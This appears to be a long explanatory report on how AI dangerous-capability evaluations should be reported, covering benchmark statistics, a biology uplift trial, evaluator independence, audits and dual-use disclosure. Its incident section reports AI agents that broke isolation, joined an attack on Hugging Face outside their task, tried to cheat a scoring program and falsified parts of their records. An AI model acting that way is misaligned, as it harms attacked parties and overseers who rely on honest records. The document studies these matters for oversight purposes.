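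Repeated answers to the same question are also not independent. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each, evaluators should average the ten answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. In an example from Miller with questions of widely varying difficulty, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions.

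### Accuracy on this test and on similar questions

A model that gives the same answers every time and gets 83 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of exactly 83% on those questions. The 74–89% interval describes how well the model would do on the wider set of questions that the test represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

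The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from the model answering the same question differently on different runs. Generalized accuracy has that uncertainty plus the uncertainty from the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the usual standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on similar questions.

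Claims about risk nearly always concern generalized accuracy, because no attacker will ask exactly the questions on the test. But generalized accuracy only covers questions similar to those in the benchmark, and a practical problem in a laboratory may not be. Generalized accuracy is also hard to estimate when the model saw the test questions in training.

Keller and colleagues recommend a method common in other fields, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. A simple version is:

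log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance of a right answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1.6 has an 83% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 40% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population, so it can estimate how the AI model would do on other questions from that population.

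Keller and colleagues tried this with 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST presents, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the language models, so developers shouldn't assume that a language model lacks expert knowledge because it fails the "expert" questions.

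The method can also separate two kinds of variation that an average hides. Some of the language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, their results on the table task varied less when a question was repeated and more from one question to another. An evaluator could therefore look for the kinds of table question the models got wrong, while the failures on logical arguments were harder to predict.

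The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents Princeton researchers' evidence that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. The researchers ran each task five times with 14 models and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. They want reports to include how much results vary between runs of each task. For example, two agents could both average 20% on a hacking test, one because it has a one-in-five chance against any system and the other because it always breaks into the same fifth of them. Someone who can keep trying would probably get into far more systems with the first agent.

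Mixed models produce narrower intervals partly because they assume more, for example about how difficulty varies across questions. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions. A report on one model and one small test usually needs only a Wilson interval and a statement of which kind of accuracy the interval describes.

### Human baselines

People's scores are uncertain too. Suppose the individual scores of the 19 scientists who took OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA had a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of their average would be 15 ÷ √19, or 3.4 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 7 points on either side of it. If a model scored five points above that average, a report could not safely claim that the model was better than scientists like these.

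The score also depends on who took the test and how hard they tried. Specialists may do badly outside their own field. People paid a flat fee have little reason to spend an hour on a difficult question unless they also get a bonus for each correct answer. Reports should therefore describe recruitment, qualifications, pay, time limits and permitted tools.

A weak human baseline can make a model look superhuman. But an unusually strong baseline is the more dangerous mistake if the developer also uses the human score as a rule-out threshold, because a model can then score higher without raising concern. A developer that takes its threshold from top experts could declare a model safe even though the model knows far more than the novices in the developer's threat model.

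McCaslin and colleagues require developers to report any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took. If the experts answered only 40 of the 100 questions, the report should also give the model's score on those 40. Developers must also briefly justify using a human statistic other than the average or the measure they used for the model. These requirements would reveal when a developer compares a model's best of five attempts with people's average on a single attempt. When there is no human baseline, developers can use scores from earlier models, or expert judgement if they describe how they obtained it.

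### A laboratory trial with a null result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI uplift for novices in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

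Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received an hourly wage and a completion bonus. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first success rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial did not find that AI helped, but it didn't rule that out either, because the data are compatible with effects ranging from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6.

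The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them 90% power with about 75 people in each group. After the trial, they recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate, 6.6%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By the formula used earlier, detecting a doubling of the odds with 80% power would take roughly 315 people in each group, even with the researchers' one-sided test.

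Calculating power for specified effects in this way is useful. Some researchers instead calculate it for the effect they observed, which adds no information because it only restates the P value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect).

Hong and colleagues also disclose two changes to their plan. They had registered a test that relies on large numbers, then replaced it with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. They also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, because they had given participants only small amounts of material. They made both changes before finding out who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

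### Secondary results and later analyses

The cell culture result is the most tempting one for a headline, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The one-sided P value was 0.059, just above the 0.05 limit. Among the 128 people who met the attendance rule, it was 0.025. But excluding people after randomisation can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would be about 19%.

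The paper's discussion says that AI access "did improve cell culture performance", which seems a little too strong. The claim relies partly on an exploratory finding that the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That finding is a good reason to run another trial, but it doesn't replace the primary endpoint.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran a post-hoc analysis that pooled all five tasks. Their Bayesian model used the results for each task to inform estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. This is modest evidence of a benefit. The estimate applies to one typical task, so it doesn't mean that novices with AI are 42% more likely to produce a virus.

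Another result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But nobody can reach a late step in a task without completing the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are closely related, like questions from one template.

| Result | Wording the evidence supports | Overclaim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | The trial found no significant difference but could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase | AI does not help novices |
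| Cell culture: 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without | Success was higher with AI, but the difference was not significant in the full group | AI makes novices better at cell culture |
| Pooled estimate: 1.42 times | A post-hoc analysis suggests a modest benefit, though no benefit is also plausible | AI raises success by 42% |

The abstract meets this standard fairly well. It gives the primary result first, labels the pooled estimate as post-hoc and includes its interval. A developer that cites the trial in a model report should keep those labels and add that the trial used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Newer models may give better advice, and users may get more out of them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though their work often depended on judging what they could see.

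## Outside review and conflicts of interest

Even a carefully worded result depends on choices that readers can't see, such as which tests to run and what to put in the summary. Readers therefore need to know who made those choices and who could overrule them. A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, because a worrying result may delay a product it has spent heavily on. An outside evaluator has a milder conflict, because even if it takes no money from the developer, it usually needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release.

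A conflict of interest is a reason to examine a finding's method and wording more closely, though it doesn't make the finding wrong. METR promises to reduce its conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies.

### What to disclose

A funding statement should cover free computing as well as fees. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens. The statement should also cover grants for policy work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, discloses that Google supported the project. This matters because Google is one of the companies that would have to give outsiders access. The disclosure is a decent minimum, and a fuller one would include the amount and whether Google commented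 on drafts.

Prior ties include past jobs at the developer, shares in it and other contracts with it. The statement "the developer reviewed a draft" is too vague, because it could mean that the developer corrected factual errors, removed confidential details or had the power to stop publication. The report should state which of these powers the developer had and what changed because of its review.

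The evaluator should list the model versions and internal data it saw, how long it had, and what it asked for but didn't get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refused requests are easy to leave out, but without them readers can't tell whether an evaluator looked for a danger and found nothing or lacked the access to look for it.

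### Audit cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues surveyed 25 earlier works and interviewed ten experts, then proposed a standard format for this kind of context in *Audit Cards* (2025). An audit card can be a separate document or part of a model report. It covers six kinds of context, and evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations for each.

The researchers also scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one.

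| Kind of context | What to report | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system, the purpose of the test, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how the score relates to the capability | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Access to the model, with or without safeguards, plus time, computing and funding | 0.35 |
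| Integrity | How the auditors got the job, who paid them and what incentives they had | 0.15 |
| Review | Any independent review of the methods, contact details and a route for corrections | 1.10 |

Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information about access, and only three gave any about integrity. Developers wrote those three, one on Cohere's Aya model and two on Google's Gemini models. None of the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute gave any information about integrity, although independence is the main thing these bodies offer.

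Staufer and colleagues scored only what each report disclosed, so a zero is not a sign of a hidden conflict. The sample is also old, and some evaluators have since published much clearer policies. But, as with STREAM, a report can score well by disclosing poor practice. For example, an evaluator could score well on integrity by disclosing that the developer had chosen it, paid it and promised it a bonus for favorable results.

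### Payment, editing rights and publication

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include SecureBio, has gone further and set rules for conduct. Its AEF-1 standard, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, lists "minimum operating conditions" (quoted in Charnock and colleagues) for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the features under test.

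SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes how it meets the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. The details under each heading are SecureBio's own practice, and other members' may differ. For example, SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and promises to tell readers if its access was inadequate.

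SecureBio also tries to stop developers from training their models to do well on its tests. It keeps some questions to itself and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it runs for companies. It gives companies only summary statistics, so they can't work out which questions their models got wrong.

OpenAI sets out its position in two documents. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) covers method. It advises evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: that a model can do something when testers try hard to bring it out, that one model beats another under equal conditions, or that safeguards withstand a particular attack. It also advises them to explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken questions and deliberate underperformance.

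Token budgets also affect independence, because an evaluator that relies on free credits from the developer may have to stop testing early. The number of credits the developer gives can therefore affect how dangerous its model looks. When the UK institute raised its budget on simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI wants evaluators to call a score like this a lower bound.

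OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for coding agents. The request is sensible, since many users will work with the model that way, but a report should mention it because it means the developer helped choose the method.

The May guidance does not cover payment, editing or who may publish. OpenAI's earlier *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) covers all three and includes excerpts from the company's contracts.

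| Source | Payment | Control of the text | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit cards (Staufer and colleagues) | Disclose it | Disclose any independent review | Left open |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio summarises it | Minimise conflicts of interest | The evaluator keeps its analytic autonomy | Transparent methods and results, with protection for sensitive information |
| SecureBio's principles | Costs only, or nothing; never dependent on results; always disclosed | The developer may identify confidential business information but may not hide bad results | SecureBio publishes its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate |
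| OpenAI, November 2025 | Offered to every assessor; never dependent on results | OpenAI checks confidentiality and factual accuracy | Needs OpenAI's written approval |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

SecureBio and OpenAI agree that payment must not depend on the result, but they differ more over publication. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract requires OpenAI's approval to publish and doesn't limit its grounds for refusing. The contract also treats its own terms and outputs from unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator might need permission to disclose terms that readers need to know.

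SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release and published its own report on GPT-5.5, so the arrangement can work. OpenAI calls its excerpts illustrative, and SecureBio may have negotiated better terms. But SecureBio's rule against hiding bad results could conflict with OpenAI's right of approval, and a report should state which would have taken precedence.

The hope of another contract can influence an evaluator even when payment doesn't depend on the result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would make evaluators less dependent on any one client. But under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money, so the evaluators' independence would still depend heavily on who chose them.

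### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access that combine the first two.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
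| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can examine the internals fully and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The information given to outside evaluators might include training data, details of the safeguards and the developer's own test results. The time they have for testing ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues argue that more information and time would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, because evaluators could use better methods and repeat tests that went wrong.

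The labels are useful, but a report should still describe the three parts separately, because an evaluator with full access for two days may learn less than one who can only send requests but has a month.

### Levels of assurance

An access level describes what evaluators could see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a separate scale for how much confidence the evaluators' conclusions deserve. They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a leading developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices, using secure access to nonpublic information. Such an audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

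The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The proposal makes this the baseline for all developers of frontier models.
- AAL-2 adds more nonpublic information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. This is the near-term goal for the leading companies.
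- AAL-3 would leave auditors with fewer untested assumptions about the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

On this scale, every audit possible today depends partly on trusting the company. An audit report should therefore list the statements that the auditors accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their key assumptions stop being true, which would be useful for models that change every few weeks.

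To protect auditors' independence, the paper proposes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that might gain from greater demand for audits. The paper lists every author's affiliation, so readers can take this into account.

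Legally required audits are a separate matter, and most of this proposal would need companies to agree to it.

### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use a model's word probabilities to work out parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, often just before a release.

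Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, secure reading rooms and one employee to handle requests. Evaluators can also help by limiting who has access to information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename when discussing it.

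The developers' case is strongest for white-box access, since a leak could be very damaging. It is much weaker for internal test results or a list of model versions, which an evaluator can read on the company's premises without taking a copy.

Some tests are also too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained them further to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It asked outside assessors to review this work instead of redoing it, and according to OpenAI, their comments changed the final procedure. The company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. This kind of review can't catch everything an independent test would, but readers can see where the assessors and the developer disagreed.

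The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's own expertise, "where appropriate". That leaves the decision to the developer, so its report should explain why it invited outsiders to check some claims and not others.

### Access is not evidence

A sentence like "METR had early access to the model" describes a relationship between METR and the developer. It is evidence about the model only if METR used the access to test a claim that could have turned out false, and could publish the result either way.

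Granting access can be mildly reassuring, because a company with something to hide would be less likely to invite anyone in, but it means little when the company also chooses the questions, the dates and the data. Access mainly limits what an evaluator could have found, so the report also has to describe what the evaluator did with it.

### The reports on the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its account of how its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint report the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages respectively. The joint report is longer but covers much less of the incident.

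| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigators | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike and other outside advisers | Two people from METR and one from Redwood |
| Evidence | Its own systems and staff | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site |
| Warning signs before July | Included | Incidents in training were out of scope |
| Later break-in to OpenAI's own systems | Included | Out of scope |
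| OpenAI's planned fixes | Included | Out of scope |
| The agents' reasoning in their own words | Almost none | Up to 30 excerpts, plus paraphrases |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses nearly everything that an audit card would cover about the arrangement. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any nonpublic information. The first page states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This resembles an attestation about withheld details, except that the investigators are vouching for their own report.

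OpenAI influenced more than the redactions. After receiving its feedback, the investigators corrected errors and also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Few evaluators are this candid, and the admission makes the report more trustworthy. It also shows that an unpaid evaluator can feel pressure to stay on good terms with a company. A short list of the changes in emphasis would have let readers judge how much that pressure mattered.

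The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But they could not vouch for OpenAI's account of the incident, because they had not seen its report before publication and checking it was outside their scope. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions their work and describes CrowdStrike as helping to validate key findings. A hurried reader might conclude that all three had endorsed the report.

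OpenAI's account of the agents' motives is compatible with METR and Redwood's but less specific. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat it, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for including essentially none of the models' own reasoning. Readers have to rely on METR and Redwood's excerpts for that reasoning, and OpenAI capped the number of direct quotations to protect its intellectual property.

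The case also shows that investigators can have access to data and still lack reliable evidence. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some messages were missing from the data. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of the record, on a small scale, in about 7% of the evaluated transcripts.

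More access helped. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, first to answer questions about how it had put the data together, and then to supply a fuller set of transcripts because their second draft had pointed out gaps.

According to the full report, OpenAI put 26 June to 13 July in scope, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, gives the period in scope as 7 to 13 July in a summary for Redwood. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that the earlier days were also in scope and that the investigators read few transcripts from them.

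A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and suggested that legislators consider requiring this for severe incidents. The investigators, however, thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because voluntary access quickly produced facts, within weeks, that the public would probably not have had otherwise, but OpenAI decided which questions to leave out.

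METR has since called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

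## Deciding which dual-use details to publish

OpenAI had commercial reasons for limiting what METR and Redwood could quote. Evaluators who test whether a model could help make a biological weapon have a more serious reason to leave things out. Their questions, answer keys and methods may be dual-use, which means they could help someone cause the harm the test is about. Readers need some of the same details to judge the test, so evaluators have to decide what to publish, what to show only to people they trust, and what to withhold.

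### Four reasons to withhold

A note such as "omitted for security reasons" can stand for several different worries, and each has its own remedy.

| Reason | Example | When it stops applying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help to attackers | An answer key that contains a working laboratory procedure | Perhaps never |
| Attention to a weakness | The news that one particular model is good at a dangerous task and has poor safeguards | When the developer fixes the weakness, or when it is common knowledge |
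| Contamination | The full set of test questions, which could end up in a later model's training data | When evaluators retire the test |
| Commercial secrecy | The data a developer used for extra training | When competitors have caught up |

The only misuse concerns are help to attackers and unwanted attention. Both are information hazards, meaning risks of harm from spreading true information. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of details that directly help attackers: how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens.

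A report can help attackers without giving them instructions, simply by drawing their attention to a weakness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems resist attempts to get past their safeguards, publishes an overall grade for each system. It also publishes results for each hazard and each type of attack, but only pooled across all the systems. An attacker could use a table of how each system did against each type of attack to choose which system to try first.

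Sometimes a paper's main finding is itself hazardous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level. The paper acknowledges that this finding could encourage people who had thought the work was beyond them. It was still published, with aggregated results and no operational detail, to give biosecurity specialists early warning.

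Contamination can affect harmless questions as well as dangerous ones. ISED advises evaluators to keep part of every benchmark private so they can compare a model's scores on the private and published questions. It thinks they would have to withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination much, since a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. But an evaluator can show every question to a reviewer who doesn't train models, and publish the harmless ones once the test is no longer in use.

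A confidentiality agreement is often sufficient for commercial secrets. For NeurIPS papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting a single suitable reviewer check confidential material that is not hazardous, such as a company's private testing software. A full panel of five to seven people would review material on weapons, hacking or deception.

Developers should give the reason for each omission separately. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the developers' association, would keep the training data behind a model's biology scores private, citing misuse risks, proprietary concerns and attention hazards together. A reader given that combined explanation can't tell whether a confidentiality agreement would be enough to give a reviewer access to the data.

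Developers may also withhold details for reasons they would rather not state. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed out that organisations without protection from liability may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone understand a risk. A developer that fears a lawsuit could easily claim to be withholding such information to prevent misuse.

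Leaving out a whole test is much more serious than leaving out a detail, because readers can allow for a visible redaction but not for a test they don't know about. A report should therefore at least mention every test that bears on its conclusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, asks evaluators to explain what limited publication and how they deal with the "file drawer", meaning evaluations that nobody reports.

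### Four disclosure schemes

Several organisations have proposed rules for deciding who gets to see what.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Levels | What withholding costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum, March 2025 | Type of information, adjusted for the result | Public; trusted networks; private | Nothing stated |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues), August 2025 | Whether a required detail is sensitive | Public; shared with an independent party that gives an attestation | Nothing, if the attestation is in the report |
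| ISED, 2026 | Audience | Public; trusted actors; developers and system owners | Nothing stated |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues, May 2026 | Whether anyone outside can check the evidence | T1, public; T2, controlled; T3, restricted | A weaker claim |

The Forum's brief draws on expert discussions and describes its member companies' preliminary thinking. Its public tier includes the research question, general method, participants' backgrounds, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks (including government agencies, selected researchers and other developers) would also get full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation. The private tier covers training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. Under this deliberately precautionary approach, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard.

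STREAM begins with a list of what the public needs and then lets developers remove the sensitive parts, but a developer that wants to omit a required detail has to find an independent party to look at it. The Forum's scheme instead requires anyone who wants to publish a detail to be confident that it is safe.

ISED also starts from maximum transparency, but it adjusts the level of detail to the reader. Developers may need a full description of a jailbreak to fix the model, while the public needs only enough to understand the result. This approach is practical for a red-team report, which may need three versions. It is less helpful when a detail is useful to both the public and attackers, because they read the same version.

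Only Vishwarupe and colleagues connect how much evidence is kept secret with how strong the conclusion can be. At T1, authors publish enough for others to rerun the test, and the claim gets full support. At T2, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the evidence, and the public gets a summary, the reasons for the redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered. The claim can be strong but qualified. At T3, nobody outside can review the evidence, even in confidence. The authors may mention the result as context, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

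Their invented example concerns a paper on a model called Frontier-7B, with one claim at each level:

- T1: on a public test, safety training raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 71% to 94%.
- T2: the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- T3: 90 days of monitoring suggest that incidents did not escalate.

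The panel finds the T2 claim adequately supported but lists three caveats. The authors tested no agents, and they did not check whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. The autograder disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not allow for this when comparing the result with the threshold.

That last caveat could matter a great deal. With 2,400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error is at most about two points either side of the score, but the autograder's mistakes would move the score by eight points if they all went in the same direction. Someone who read only the public summary would see a very large test and might think the result was precise.

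Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction as an example of evidence that may be too sensitive even for confidential review. Under T3, researchers who ran the most realistic test could therefore be limited to the weakest claim. T3 still treats the evidence correctly, because readers shouldn't accept a conclusion that nobody independent has checked. But it gives developers a reason to arrange secure review before they design such a test.

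The labels can also mislead readers, because the Forum's "Tier 3" is not the same as Vishwarupe and colleagues' "T3". The Forum's private tier, Tier 3, lets evaluators and national security agencies see a test set when they need it for a decision. If those evaluators are independent and can report their conclusions, the same test set could count as T2 evidence for Vishwarupe and colleagues.

### One invented report under two schemes

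A company tests a model on 150 short-answer questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The model scores 41% and experts average 62%. The company also runs a small uplift study with novices and concludes that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. The table shows where each part of its report would go.

| Part of the report | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
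| Research question and general field | Public | Public |
| Type of attacker, route to harm and the help they would need, in outline | Probably public | Public |
| Full threat model, with each step and the materials involved | Trusted networks, or mostly private for the gravest threats | Not required |
| Model tested | Usually public | Public, with the exact version |
| One sample question with the pathogen blanked out | Public | Public, with a sample answer |
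| All 150 questions and the answer key | Private | Not required |
| Scores for the model and the experts | Usually public | Public, with a measure of uncertainty |
| Hours spent on elicitation | May be public | Public, as part of a full account |
| Prompts, tools and extra training | Trusted networks | Public, except for sensitive parts |
| A working way past the safeguards | Private, at least until fixed | Can be left out if an independent party has it |
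| How much the test counted, and what would have changed the conclusion | Mostly trusted networks | Public |
| Detailed methods of the uplift study | Trusted networks or private | Outside the 28 criteria, but the guidance favours disclosure where safe |

Under both schemes, a published report would include a sample question, the scores and the limitations, but not the answer key. The Forum also wants some things that STREAM's criteria for benchmarks leave out, such as a statement of the limitations of the study as a whole.

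Several of the Forum's placements depend on the result. For example, it would normally name the model, but not if doing so would reveal a weakness that significantly increases biological risk. Its advice is unclear when the model is already on sale. In one passage it favors naming such a model so that outside security experts can help, but in a later one it favors not disclosing that a particular model has a serious exploitable weakness. The best course is probably to tell the developer immediately, set a deadline for a fix, and name the model afterwards.

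### Threat models, risk judgements and uplift studies

The conflict over threat models is mostly about detail. STREAM's sample threat model gives only a broad class of pathogen and one general obstacle, laboratory technique. A "fully specified" model in the Forum's sense would presumably describe the whole route step by step, which STREAM doesn't call for.

The workshop participants also suggested distinguishing between a risk model's structure and its exact numbers. They thought the structure was often more useful to others, while the numbers may be more sensitive and apply only to one situation. The invented company could publish a diagram with boxes for planning, acquiring materials, laboratory work and release, and show which box its test covers. It would share the estimated chance of success at each step only with a government institute, because an attacker could use those figures to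 decide where to concentrate.

The Forum and STREAM disagree more seriously about interpretation. The Forum would publish an overall risk level but keep detailed risk interpretation within trusted networks. STREAM requires developers to explain how much each test contributed and what results would have changed their minds. STREAM's rule is better, because a sentence such as "we would have raised the risk level if the model had scored above 60%" gives an attacker almost no help, and readers can't judge the conclusion without it. A developer could still withhold an explanation of why a particular score would matter so much if that explanation described a promising route to a weapon.

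Under the Forum's brief, the detailed methods of uplift studies should stay private or within trusted networks, but the participants' backgrounds and results can be public. Evaluators following STREAM's preliminary guidance should disclose as much about the task as is feasible and advisable. They should also report what training participants had in using AI, which models participants could use, whether safeguards were on, and how cheating or sharing between groups was handled.

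Published research has already disclosed more than the Forum recommends. Hong and colleagues published enough about their laboratory trial for readers to see how little its null result ruled out. This was fairly safe because participants worked with harmless materials. A study using a dangerous agent would need more redaction, but there is no good reason to hide how the researchers assigned participants to groups or how long the participants worked.

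### The dispute over elicitation

According to a footnote in the brief, many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation methods, but there wasn't enough agreement to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, the brief allows general principles, such as the use of tools, and estimates of effort, such as hours spent. STREAM requires at least a list of elicitation methods. For full credit, a developer must also describe how it designed its prompts, what data it used for any extra training, and the limits on time and text.

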